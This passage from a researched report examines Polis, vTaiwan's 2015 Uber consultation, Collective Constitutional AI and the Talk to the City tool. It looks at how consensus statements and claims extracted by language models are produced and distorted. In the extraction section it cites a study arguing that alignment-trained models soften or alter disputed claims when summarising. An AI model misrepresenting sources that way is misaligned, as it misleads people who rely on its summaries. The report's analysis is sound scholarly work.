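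In a 2018 Polis conversation, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, wrote and voted on statements in answer to a question about what should change in the area. Connor lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agree to disagree votes, a cruder measure than the consensus score. They show broad agreement on specific proposals, such as improving traffic flow, "especially on Scottsville Road" (612 agree, 29 disagree), and having officials abstain from voting on projects they have connections to (509 to 23). But all ten are requests or statements of need, as expected from the question, and evidence alone could not settle any of them. Some also make more than one point. One combines a request for more citizens to be involved in development with a complaint that developers "are calling the shots".

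In 2023 Polis's developers tested whether Anthropic's language model Claude could write statements for the same town that were likely to win consensus. Claude wrote that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community" and that "Our differences make us stronger". Connor notes that Claude's statements left out the cable prices, the suspicion of developers and the street names. Claude had worked from its own summary of the conversation, which already omitted most of these details. The developers did not put Claude's statements to residents, so nobody knows whether these generic versions would have won more votes.

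### Whether the agreed statements amount to a consensus

Connor's main criticism is of the voting itself, and it applies with or without a language model. Connor argues that Polis's developers have redefined consensus, which people used to reach by talking, as a pattern that a computer finds in data. Connor calls the results "illusions of consensus" because people form opinions in relation to one another, while Polis collects votes on isolated sentences.

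Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, reached a similar view after trying Polis once. The software reported consensus, but de la Rive Box saw "no substantive connections between the statements" and doubted that this was consensus. The association decided to build an alternative, partly because of concerns about giving data to an American company.

This is one organiser's experience, and Connor found no other public criticism like it, but the observation is hard to dispute. Polis compares statements only through their votes, so the highest-scoring ones may cover traffic, cable prices and planning without forming an argument. Even if the statements are all about one subject, the group has not agreed on how they fit together.

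The developers did not respond to Connor's attempts to contact them, so their case here comes from earlier writing. Small and colleagues say that Polis maps opinion for later processes to use, and that trained facilitators remain vital. Hypha, a technology cooperative whose members contribute to Polis, calls it a "decision-supporting tool" and warns that poorly framed questions can spoil a conversation. If the agreed statements are an agenda for a later meeting, they do not have to form an argument. De la Rive Box also wanted such a meeting.

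Small and colleagues also argue that Polis takes power away from the survey's designer, because participants can raise points that nobody expected. A traditional poll contains only the questions its author thought of. They believe that ballots and political parties force people to compress many separate opinions into a single choice.

These arguments are a convincing defence of Polis as a way to listen. They do less to justify the word "consensus", or the assumption, which Connor finds in the developers' talks, that agreement already exists beneath political manoeuvring. In a 2018 talk, co-founder Christopher Small said that common ground appears once you remove the backroom dealing and "horse trading". But horse trading can create agreement as well as hide it, as it may have for the peacebuilders who combined demands for a ceasefire and the release of hostages.

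### Other ways to choose statements

Researchers in computational social choice, which uses computer science to study voting, treat selecting statements as electing a committee. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* warns that if statements are ranked by total support, and 51% of participants agree with one set while 49% agree with another, only the first set makes the list. The paper proposes justified representation instead. For a list of five statements, this rule requires that in any fifth of the participants who all accept some statement in common, at least one person accepts something on the list.

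Agreed facts satisfy this rule easily. In the rent control example, at most 11% of residents accept neither of the council's two facts, so any list of five statements that includes both facts meets the rule. But an opponent of rent control may accept that the number of flats fell and still feel that "It made housing worse" expresses their view far better. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) sets a stricter standard to deal with this. With 100 people and five statements, it assigns each statement to 20 people. The list fails if there is a group of 20 people who all rate another statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below it.

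This stricter standard may well put divisive statements on the list, because its purpose is to represent people rather than find common ground. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) measures both representation and consensus. For each selected statement, it finds the lowest level of agreement in any political group, and the list's consensus score is the highest of these levels. A list can therefore score well on consensus with one statement that every group accepts, while the rest represent the groups' differences. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis. Feeling represented is a different aim from knowing what the other side accepts, and a council might want to publish both kinds of list.

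### A constitution for a language model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to shape AI development, used Polis statements to write a single list of principles, or constitution, for training an AI model. Anthropic's employees had written the existing constitution, and the project asked the public for another. In Anthropic's training method, called Constitutional AI, a model picks whichever of two possible responses better fits a principle, and these choices guide the training.

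For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The organisers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Polis divided the participants into two groups.

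Moderators removed most of the statements, leaving 275. They cut duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The Collective Intelligence Project did the moderation alone, using criteria set in advance, but Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that some of the decisions were subjective.

Huang and colleagues based the cut-off for agreement on the length of Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took public statements in order of consensus score, highest first, until they had 95 ideas from the public too. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each of the two groups. If Polis had found three groups, the same score would have required about 90% agreement in each.

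The researchers then merged similar statements by hand, ending with 75 principles. For example, they combined separate statements against racist or sexist remarks, against encouraging racism and against discrimination into one principle. They did this partly to keep repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, although Anthropic says it is unsure whether this was the right choice. Nobody voted on the merged versions. If 85% of people accept each of three statements, as few as 55% might accept all three. The share is probably much higher for statements this similar, but the researchers did not measure it.

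They also reworded each statement to fit the training method. For example, a statement that the AI should "never" provide information unless it is very confident became an instruction to choose the response "least likely" to do so. This replaced an absolute ban with a comparison between two responses, either of which might break the original rule.

The process excluded statements about disputed trade-offs. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither had enough support across the two groups. As with the rent control vote, the process kept the considerations but not how to weigh them against each other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The process also excluded statements with low overall support, including "AI should not give advice" and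 "AI should have emotion".

Some of the principles that passed have almost no content. The model must choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and elsewhere the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". A high consensus score clearly does not screen out platitudes, but specific ideas also passed, such as accommodating people with disabilities, encouraging users to consult other sources, and resisting tricks meant to make the model ignore its rules. All of the principles concern how an AI should behave, so none is a checkable fact.

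Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other declined to take a view. The public model also refused to write a very scary story about death, which the researchers connect with the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". People who voted for an AI that isn't scary may not have wanted to ban scary stories, but the researchers could not tell this from votes on a short statement.

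### Developments up to 2026

Legal scholars have since discussed the exercise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public model's equal or better performance points towards a more democratic way of training AI. The test results support the claim that public input need not make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, since Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles. Who writes the rules also remains an open question. The blog post *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who describes Claude's constitution as a set of "private, top-down norms".

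Governments have continued to use Polis and software derived from it. Gelauff lists a version for the UK Department for Education in 2025–2026 and a national platform in Finland called Voxit. The Slovak organisation DEMDIS ran 22 of the 119 conversations in the study. By August 2026, Voxit and another platform, Agora Citizen Network, had replaced Polis's mathematical engine with a separate program. Agora Citizen Network also lets participants choose the order in which they read statements, instead of relying on a formula that favours statements that others have already accepted.

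## vTaiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber

Polis owes much of its reputation to a 2015 consultation in Taiwan about Uber. The company's uberX service let people carry paying passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence, and taxi associations wanted the government to stop it. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process for working out new rules with the public. In December 2014, Jaclyn Tsai, a government minister, asked for help at a hackathon held by g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, and volunteers from the community then built vTaiwan. Earlier that year, protesters in the Sunflower Movement had occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China, and the government was trying to regain public trust.

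Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) divides the process into four stages:

- proposal: volunteers and officials choose an issue, research it and identify the people it affects
- opinion: organisers publish the documents with a glossary, and the public responds online, partly through Polis
- reflection: stakeholders and experts discuss the results at a broadcast meeting
- legislation: organisers and officials turn any rough consensus into a guideline or a bill, or the government explains why it will not

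Facilitators also use a method in which people share facts first, then feelings, then opinions, and only then make decisions.

The organisers adapted this sequence for Uber. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who presented the Polis results and later became Taiwan's digital minister, said the existing process did not work in this case because its legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing. The organisers instead opened with voting on Polis from mid-July to mid-August 2015, and held the broadcast meeting on 27 August. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), they still described their work at that point as "stage zero", the collection of opinions before the actual discussion.

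### A vote on feelings

On its consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), vTaiwan asked whether uberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental firms. Participants had to begin each statement with 我覺得 (which can mean "I feel" or "I think"), write a separate statement for each feeling, and avoid questions. The page linked to reference material, which participants did not vote on.

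The organisers gathered facts in documents and later heard more at the meeting, but they used Polis mainly for opinions and proposals. Popular retellings often leave out this distinction. A participant could vote that uberX cars should carry insurance without anyone establishing whether they already did. Some participants still made factual claims, such as that Uber was cheaper than a taxi or that its drivers were more careful. But a vote on such a statement is hard to interpret, because someone may share the feeling without having evidence for the claim.

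The question also invited a yes-or-no answer. Small and colleagues, who used this consultation as their main example of Polis, advise against binary questions because they can produce a conversation with too few dimensions.

### How many people took part

Accounts of the consultation give different numbers, partly because they count different things. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, about 100 of whom wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and Polis's usual exclusion of people who cast too few votes, their analysis covered 1,238 people and 98 statements. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public*, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. The participant ID numbers in their data run past 2,500, so Polis evidently assigned IDs to some people they did not count. Some accounts say 4,500 people took part, a figure that may include visitors who never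 voted.

The usual totals probably also include votes from after the meeting, where the organisers said that online discussion would continue for at least another 30 days. Uber's published analysis of the data that vTaiwan released on 15 August covered a little over 30,000 interactions. Moats and Tseng's list of statements, which ends on 9 August, has 145 entries. The stakeholders at the meeting therefore seem to have been discussing about two thirds of the votes and three quarters of the statements that later accounts describe.

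The participants were not a random sample, because the organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a wider mix of people by region and gender. Tang later said that a rough consensus emerged even though platform companies had mobilised many people. In an interview on archive.tw (2018), Tang said another shortcoming was that the taxi drivers, unions and fleets included were all from northern Taiwan, because Uber then operated only around Taipei.

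### From four groups to two

With the help of a Polis data scientist, Moats and Tseng reconstructed the opinion groups for each day of the month. Polis found four groups on 15 July, three on 16 July and two on 17 July, and there were still two at the end. Small and colleagues describe these two groups as supporters and opponents of Uber and similar services.

Accounts differ on which group was larger. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that the anti-Uber group was about twice the size of the pro-Uber group after a few days. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* includes machine-translated extracts from a 2016 blog post by Tang, in which the anti-Uber group has 45% of participants and the pro-Uber group grows from 54% to 56%. Moats and Tseng found more opponents than supporters on the third day,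 but more supporters by the end.

Small and colleagues' map of the participants shows one long cloud of points, which the algorithm cut in two, with no gap between the groups. The main axis, which roughly measured attitudes to Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The next axis accounted for 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, on which most people agreed. So the division over Uber was real, but it left most of the differences between participants unexplained.

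### What kinds of statement won agreement

Uber's analysis gives the wording and vote totals of many statements. The table sorts these by kind, along with two divisive statements from Small and colleagues.

| Statement, shortened | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sharing economy can reduce waste | causal claim | 87% of 413 voters agreed |
| Uber can create flexible jobs | causal claim | 87% of 417 |
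| Hailing a car by app makes detours less likely | causal claim | 84% of 415 |
| Safety comes first | value judgement | 94% of 471 |
| uberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | proposal | 92% of 555 |
| The government should improve the supervision of taxis so that they match Uber's quality | proposal | 95% of 233 |
| Uber's protections are sufficient, so it should be allowed to operate | value judgement and proposal | 81% of Uber users, 34% of others |
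| Uber's drivers are safer | descriptive fact | the two groups differed |
| Taxi drivers have bad manners | descriptive fact and value judgement | the anti-Uber group tended to disagree |

Uber chose which results to publish, and it gave percentages for all voters or for users and non-users, but not for the two opinion groups. Still, if both groups cast the same number of votes, 87% agreement overall means at least 74% in each. Small and colleagues also list less waste and flexible employment among the points with broad support.

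The vote therefore produced some agreement on causal claims, but only weak ones. The claim that sharing "can reduce waste" is true if sharing ever saves anything. At the August meeting, a transport ministry official accepted that Uber put idle cars to use, but said that full-time taxis would then stand idle for longer. Another speaker wanted the gains and losses added up before deciding whether the country benefited. Participants had not voted on the net effect, which was the more useful question for a regulator.

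Tang said the majority opinions began with "very general reflections", such as that laws change with time and that passengers' safety matters most. On another occasion, Tang summarised the consensus as three requirements for Uber: pay taxes, display registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. These are proposals rather than statements of fact, but they are more specific than the general reflections because an inspector can check whether a company has met them.

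### What the rewording lost

Small and colleagues point out that several subjects divided people in one wording and united them in another. They give three examples:

| Divisive wording | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Taxi drivers "have bad manners" | Taxi service could be improved |
| Uber is sufficiently regulated | Fair regulation and insurance are important |
| Uber's drivers are safer | Safety is a top priority |

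They count this in favour of letting participants write the statements. But each divisive wording is about how things are, while the agreed wording is about what matters or what could be better. People agreed after the subject moved away from the disputed facts. The rent control example is the opposite, because people there agreed on the facts and disagreed on the verdict.

"Taxi service could be improved" is true of almost any taxi service, and it leaves out what is wrong and who is at fault. A regulator who knows that drivers are rude can train or discipline them, but the vaguer statement gives no reason to choose that over ordering newer cars. The rewording also removed an insult, which is probably why taxi drivers could accept it. To keep the content, an organiser could have looked up how many passengers had complained about rudeness and asked participants to vote on that number.

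The statement with 95% support keeps some of the content that this short version loses. It makes the government responsible, names supervision and evaluation as the means, and sets Uber's quality as the standard. Opponents of Uber who voted for it made the awkward concession that passengers were getting better service from Uber. A statement can therefore be reworded without losing its substance, but none of these agreed versions settles whether taxi drivers were rude or whether Uber's drivers were safer.

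### The moderator's part

Before voting opened, a moderator entered statements about participants' identities, such as "I am a Taxi driver", and about specific issues, including insurance, tax and the marking of cars. The moderator later removed or rewrote many of the public's contributions. Polis did not yet choose statements by priority, so Small and colleagues advised moderators to keep the list short and make good use of participants' time.

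The list in Moats and Tseng's appendix shows how much this changed. Of the 145 statements, 46 came from the moderator's account and 99 from other accounts. The moderator kept 44 from the moderator's account but only 36 from the others, so more than half of the surviving statements were in the moderator's words. Many were shorter versions of something a participant had written. For example, one participant complained that Uber was registered as an IT company while running a taxi service, that its drivers had not passed the taxi exam and that nobody would be responsible after an accident, and demanded that the government revoke its licence. The moderator removed this comment, as the rule about separate statements required, although its parts had formed an argument.

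Rewriting also changed the meaning of some statements. One participant predicted that taxi drivers would find a way to survive, as they had in the past by joining occupational associations. Seven minutes later, the moderator entered this as a statement praising Uber for challenging the tradition of having to join those associations.

This matters for the best-known story about the consultation, in which each side softened its position to win over the other. According to Tang, one group began by saying "We don't negotiate with criminals", and the other by saying they preferred to call an Uber even when the street was full of taxis. After a week, Tang said, the first group was arguing only that the transport ministry had a duty to fine unlicensed drivers, and the second that Uber let drivers work without having to belong to a single fleet. MIT Technology Review similarly describes members of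 both groups writing and refining statements that everyone could support.

But on 30 June, two weeks before voting began, the moderator had entered a statement about the ministry's duty to crack down on unlicensed taxis. The pro-Uber statement closely resembles the moderator's sentence about occupational associations, although the translations differ. If these are the same statements, the groups voted for moderate statements that the moderator had supplied, rather than softening their own. By 30 June the moderator had also raised all three requirements in Tang's summary. The statement with 95% support is a better example of a participant finding common ground, since Tang credits it in the blog post to a participant named Irvin Chen.

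Moats and Tseng doubt that two groups adequately described the participants. They drew a network linking each person to the statements they agreed with, and found many links across the divide. People in the anti-Uber group often liked Uber's low prices and flexible work, and objected to legalising it in its current form. People in the pro-Uber group often wanted it to insure passengers and follow local rules. Other participants were more concerned with the taxi industry's long-standing problems, such as oversupply and old-fashioned management. Some rejected the consultation itself, arguing that Uber was illegal and the government should simply enforce the law. The moderator's short version of that view received more disagree votes than any other statement.

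Moats and Tseng acknowledge that the network makes the groups look closer than they were because it uses only agree votes. They also suspect that showing participants two separate groups hardened the division. Statements that simply praised or attacked Uber became more common shortly after Polis had reduced the groups to two, but we can't tell from this timing which caused which. Praise might have increased anyway as more Uber customers joined.

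### The facts at the meeting

On 27 August, officials, Uber, taxi firms, academics and volunteers met in person while almost 200 people followed online. They started from six joint recommendations (MIT Technology Review reports seven), and the facilitator immediately said that some of them contradicted each other.

The recommendation on fair rules was especially open to interpretation. In the Polis vote, 86% of 429 people had agreed that the government should regulate transport fairly and not protect vested interests. Uber's representatives took the results as support for new rules designed for car sharing. The ministry's official replied that the taxi trade was open to anyone who qualified and so was not a vested interest. Taiwan Taxi, the country's best-known fleet, thought it unfair that Uber could raise its prices at busy times while taxis had to follow the meter. The facilitator suggested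 that "vested interests" might refer to uberX itself. Everyone could support fair regulation because each meant something different by it, which is ambiguity in Dong and colleagues' sense.

The meeting also took up factual questions that the vote had left out. Uber said that it provided NT$20 million of extra insurance cover. A participant asked several times which company had issued the policy, but Uber's representatives could not name the insurer or show the document. They said that nobody had made a claim so far, and Uber's adviser promised to send the policy to the minister's office. Several people asked how much Uber earned in Taiwan and what share was taxed, but they got no figure. One speaker objected to relying on the vote at all to decide whether Uber's drivers were employees, saying that "this is not decided by public opinion, but by law."

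These were good questions for a shared list of facts because both groups could have checked the answers, which would have shown whether Uber already met the demands that participants had agreed on. But the organisers did not turn them into statements for another vote, and in her closing remarks the minister was still asking about Uber's income and its liability for accidents.

### From agreed points to regulations

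The most detailed account of what followed is the July 2018 *調查報告* ("investigation report") on Uber by the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates other public bodies. The report never mentions vTaiwan. It also shows that some of the agreed demands predated the consultation. In January 2015 the transport ministry had already told Uber that it would get no exemption from the rules on private cars and that it had to pay tax.

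In November 2015 Uber's Asia-Pacific head promised the government that the company would arrange passenger insurance, pay its taxes and either apply to run a taxi service or work with licensed operators. These promises came close to what participants had asked for. But the Control Yuan found that Uber took no concrete steps, and in July 2016 drivers took about 2,000 taxis to parliament and the presidential office in protest.

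The ministry completed rules for a new category of taxi in October 2016. These taxis could not be yellow or pick up passengers on the street. They had to work through an app that showed the driver's details, the route and an estimated fare, accepted electronic payment and let passengers rate the ride. Operators could set their own fares within a range approved by local government. Of all the legal changes, the new category is closest to the statement with 95% support, because it brought Uber's quality controls to taxis. Few firms took it up at first. By April 2018 there were 1,112 of the new taxis, or 1.3% of the total.

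The government relied on punishment to deal with Uber. An amendment to the Highway Act raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million from 6 January 2017, and over the next five weeks the authorities fined the company NT$1.031 billion in 43 penalties. Uber suspended its service on 10 February. The Control Yuan called fines on this scale plainly contrary to common sense and questioned whether they helped the taxi industry.

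Uber returned on 13 April 2017 by working with car rental firms, which supplied licensed drivers. Taxi drivers complained that this was a taxi service in disguise, and in 2019 the ministry proposed changes to the rental rules that became known as the "Uber clause". Uber's *A Failure In Due Process* protests that a vice minister told the company on 9 April that it was complying with the law, but the ministry suggested the opposite days later. Uber also accused the ministry of changing the rules without properly consulting everyone involved. It said that 10,000 drivers and more than 200 rental firms depended on the arrangement, and that the rules for the new taxis did not allow flexible pricing or hours. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2019) argued that the clause put business interests before consumers and would push drivers into unregulated work through the messaging app Line.

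Tang later called the result a success, saying that Uber had become a registered taxi fleet that did not undercut the meter, that other taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more at busy times, and that rural cooperatives could use the same law. Tang had also said in the 2018 interview that the consensus "was ratified". The final rules resemble the agreed statements in several ways. But MIT Technology Review's account, in which vTaiwan's recommendations led the government to adopt new regulations, leaves out the fines, the suspension and Uber's first return through rental firms. The consultation's contribution is hard to judge because the ministry had made some of the same demands beforehand and taxi drivers kept up their pressure afterwards.

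The agreed points also did not answer the question on the consultation page, which was whether uberX had to follow the same laws as taxis and rental firms. Over the next four years, the government largely decided that it did.

### vTaiwan since Uber

By August 2018, vTaiwan's organisers had reported 26 cases, 80% of which had led to "decisive government action". One result was a law that lets financial technology firms run small experiments under relaxed rules. A consultation on online alcohol sales produced a draft bill, but the next government withdrew it along with all other pending bills. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government could ignore its results. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that ignored recommendations would make the process look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

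MIT Technology Review also says that 200,000 people had taken part, but Participedia gives that as the size of the mailing list and reports between 350 and 2,300 participants in each Polis discussion. Even 26 discussions with 2,300 participants each would total fewer than 60,000. Much of the activity had meanwhile moved to Join, a government petition platform that also uses Polis and had nearly five million users by 2018.

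Participedia's count had reached thirty issues by 2021, only four more than in 2018. vTaiwan's influence in 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* calls the process ongoing and the longest-running national use of Polis, but the cases it names, on Uber, online sales and intimate images shared without consent, were all already in Small and colleagues' 2021 paper. In undated slides, vTaiwan invites volunteers to an online meeting every Wednesday evening.

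## Talk to the City: claims extracted from free text

Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, lets people speak or write at any length, whereas Polis limits each statement to 140 characters. A language model then extracts claims from what people said. In *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the institute's Deger Turan said that democratic input has to get past the length of a tweet.

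Nobody in the rent control vote had written a statement that rent control caused the loss of flats. If the council had collected free text by interviewing residents instead, several of them would probably have made that claim.

### From free text to a topic tree

Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe four steps, which the institute ran with OpenAI's GPT-4 models:

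1. The model reads all the responses and writes a list of topics, each with its own subtopics.
2. It goes through each response, extracts the main claims and files each claim under a subtopic, together with the words it came from.
3. It compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that have equivalent content, keeping all the source passages.
4. The software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces a web page on which readers can click through from a topic to a claim to a quotation.

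Suppose a resident tells the council: "My landlord sold up after the cap came in, and I searched for eight months. I'd still keep it, at least until they build more." The model might extract "Landlords are selling their flats", "It takes a long time to find a flat" and "The city should keep rent control". If another resident said that landlords were getting out, the model would probably merge that with the first claim and attach both quotations. The first two claims are factual and the third is a proposal, but none of the four steps separates the two kinds.

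The organiser can edit the model's instructions, including how many topics to create and how readily to merge claims. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), analysing about a hundred paragraph-long responses usually costs less than $10.

An earlier version computed its topics by grouping similar arguments. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* product page, the model first extracts the arguments, and the software then groups similar ones on a map. A set of translated notes, also called *Talk to the City*, identifies the grouping method as BERTopic, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. It then uses UMAP to reduce the lists to a few dimensions and HDBSCAN to find groups of similar texts.

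The result looks like a Polis map, but it places texts by subject, whereas Polis places people by their votes. "Rent control drove landlords out" and "Rent control did not drive landlords out" could therefore easily be neighbours. A topic tree is easier to read because the model names each topic, but it also groups claims by subject.

### Saying similar things and accepting the same claim

A large cluster shows that many people raised a point, but not that opposed groups accept it, because nobody asked the other participants what they thought of it.

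Suppose the council interviews 100 supporters of rent control and 100 opponents, and 12 supporters and 40 opponents mention that flats have disappeared. The web page would show a claim with 52 people behind it, the same total as if all 52 were opponents. The other 148 talked about something else and neither endorsed nor rejected the claim. Agreement among supporters could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone who didn't mention the claim would reject it, to 100%. The lower of the two groups' agreement rates could fall anywhere in the same range.

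To measure cross-group agreement, the organisers would have to ask people on both sides to vote on the extracted claims, including people who never mentioned them. They would also need to know each voter's group. The institute did not design the tool for this, and its process card lists validated voting as out of scope.

Adding a vote would create new problems. Twelve interviews in one of the institute's projects produced 529 claims, more than most people would be willing to vote on, so each person would have to vote on a sample. Many claims in interviews are also personal. Nobody else can vote on "I searched for eight months", and rewriting it as "Most people search for months" turns an experience into a generalisation that the speaker may not believe.

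The institute has combined claims with votes in two projects. One was Recursive Public, which collected views on priorities for AI. Its data came from Polis, and readers could filter the arguments by level of consensus. Polis participants had already voted, so the filter could use their votes as well as what they wrote. The product page doesn't give the number of participants.

The other project was a trial for the Mina Foundation, which governs a blockchain. Members voted on governance proposals and could explain their reasons, and the tool displayed the votes alongside the extracted claims. But members voted on whole proposals, so the claims only helped explain their votes. Fewer than half the members responded, and many of those who did gave no reasons.

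### Predicting who would disagree

Talk to the City normally puts the most common claims first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes an experimental extra step that looks for the most divisive ones instead. For each subtopic, the model reads everyone's claims and writes a new statement, called a crux, that would split the speakers as evenly as possible. It then lists who would agree and who would disagree, and explains why.

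The developers tried this on excerpts from up to ten essays about the future of AI. One of the cruxes was "The potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks". None of the essayists voted on it, so the model only predicted who would agree and who would disagree. The method could also predict which statements would unite people, but those predictions would also need to be checked.

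In one case, the model predicted the wrong position on a crux for Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, because it treated a claim extracted from Grace's essay as Grace's own view. The claim, that working on AI capabilities is crucial for alignment, came from a list of other people's opinions that the essay was answering. A link to the quotation would not reveal the error unless the reader also read the surrounding text.

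The developers also score each pair of cruxes for controversy. A speaker adds 1 to the score by agreeing with one crux and disagreeing with the other, 0 by taking the same position on both, and 0.5 if either position is unknown. This is an odd measure of disagreement between people. With ten speakers, a pair would get the maximum score of 10 if everyone accepted one crux and rejected the other, even though they all agreed with each other about both. The pair would score 5 if nobody had said anything relevant to either crux. The instruction to split speakers evenly should make unanimous cruxes rare, but some of the less popular subtopics had no more than two speakers.

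### The Michigan interviews

The institute's most careful check on extraction comes from Heal Michigan, a project with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that supports former prisoners and their families. In the summer of 2023, the team recorded about eight hours of video interviews with 12 people in Michigan, 10 of whom had been in prison, about their community's problems and possible solutions. Each claim on the finished web page links to a video clip of the person speaking.

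The participants then checked the claims, with these results:

| | Claims | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | 7 | 1.3% |
| Under the wrong topic | 4 | 0.8% |
| Removed as duplicates or for other reasons | 15 | 2.8% |
| All flagged claims | 26 | 4.9% |

The team corrected the first 11 and deleted the other 15. Turan and McKenzie call the deleted share, 2.84%, the "revised error rate", but it doesn't measure the errors that remain, because those claims are gone and the participants had no remaining complaints about the corrected ones. Some of the deleted claims were only duplicates, so the 1.3% is a better guide to how often the model misstated what someone had said.

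Even that figure may be too low. Six participants flagged nothing, while one flagged 13.5% of their claims. It's hard to tell whether the model did better with some people or some people checked more carefully. The institute's process card gives a less favourable figure for its projects generally, with up to 10% of extracted opinions either redundant or under the wrong topic.

The check also could not measure what the model had left out. One participant did everything right after leaving prison but could not find a home, and chose to live in an abandoned house because it felt safer than the streets. The participant repaired the house over the years, and the owner eventually signed it over. Turan and McKenzie report that this story was missing from the quotations about housing in every version of the page. The extracted claim was "there needs to be better access to housing", which few people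 would dispute and which gives policymakers little to act on.

They also write that digital literacy, jobs and housing discrimination "emerged as common ground among participants". These were problems that several people in a similar position had described. No landlords, employers or prison officials took part, so the interviews cannot show whether the other side in these disputes would accept the same claims.

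### How extraction changes a claim

Turan and McKenzie found no invented claims in the Michigan review and advise users to look for merged ideas instead. Their clearest example comes from Taiwan's AI Assembly, five workshops in 2023 at which more than 400 people contributed over 2,000 opinions. One participant had asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another had asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients. The model merged these questions into the claim that technology "may reduce the number of times caregivers visit the hospital", which neither participant had made.

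An extracted claim can also leave out the speaker's conditions. The resident who would keep rent control "at least until they build more" was recorded as a supporter of keeping it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), which is about claims in AI answers, gives a similar example in which a sentence describes someone as the architect of an immigration policy, but the extracted claim says only "an architect". The risk was greater in Michigan because, according to *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, the team deleted the interviewer's words from the transcripts, so the model received the answers without the questions.

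The model may also weaken a claim. Turan and McKenzie warned in 2024 that training models to be less offensive could bias how they represent people's opinions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, can cause them to change disputed claims in the documents they summarise. Its scoring guide has a separate category for summaries that keep a claim but express it with less confidence. This error matters especially when organisers are looking for agreement, because more people can accept "Rent control may have affected supply" than "Rent control caused the loss of flats". If the model softens the claim before a vote, the result may look like common ground.

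Quoting people exactly removes some of these errors. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection online. Their model had to support every topic with words copied from the response, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the source exactly or almost exactly. But they also told the model to choose the shortest passage that clearly supported the topic, and a short quotation such as "I'd still keep it" can be exact and still omit the condition. The matching test checks only whether the words appear in the response, so it would not catch the change in meaning.

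The choice of topics is less reliable than the quotations. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four language models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food stamps. All four judged whether a comment supported the rule with average accuracies between 93% and 96%. But one model sorted the comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237. The models rarely used the same theme labels, although some of this was probably a difference in wording. Since Talk to the City puts the topics with the most claims first, the topic the council sees first could depend on the model. One model might group claims under one large topic, "Housing supply", while another divides them among five small ones.

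Rare opinions are at particular risk of being poorly represented in summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising Americans' opinions. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, scores for people who believed they held a minority view were up to 0.08 lower than those for everyone else. On how AI had changed people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. Random groups of opinions showed almost no gap. The scores are only a rough guide, because their correlation with human ratings was about 0.48. Some people in the minority group had also written that they were unsure, and a summary can easily miss a vague answer.

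These tests used whole summaries. Talk to the City processes each response separately, which should help it catch rare claims, but it then lists the most common topics first, which is a poor order for finding agreement. Tang credited a single participant in vTaiwan's consultation on Uber with the statement that won 95% support. In a set of interviews, that statement would have appeared near the bottom of the page as one person's claim, and nobody would have learned how many others agreed.

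### Adding the vote

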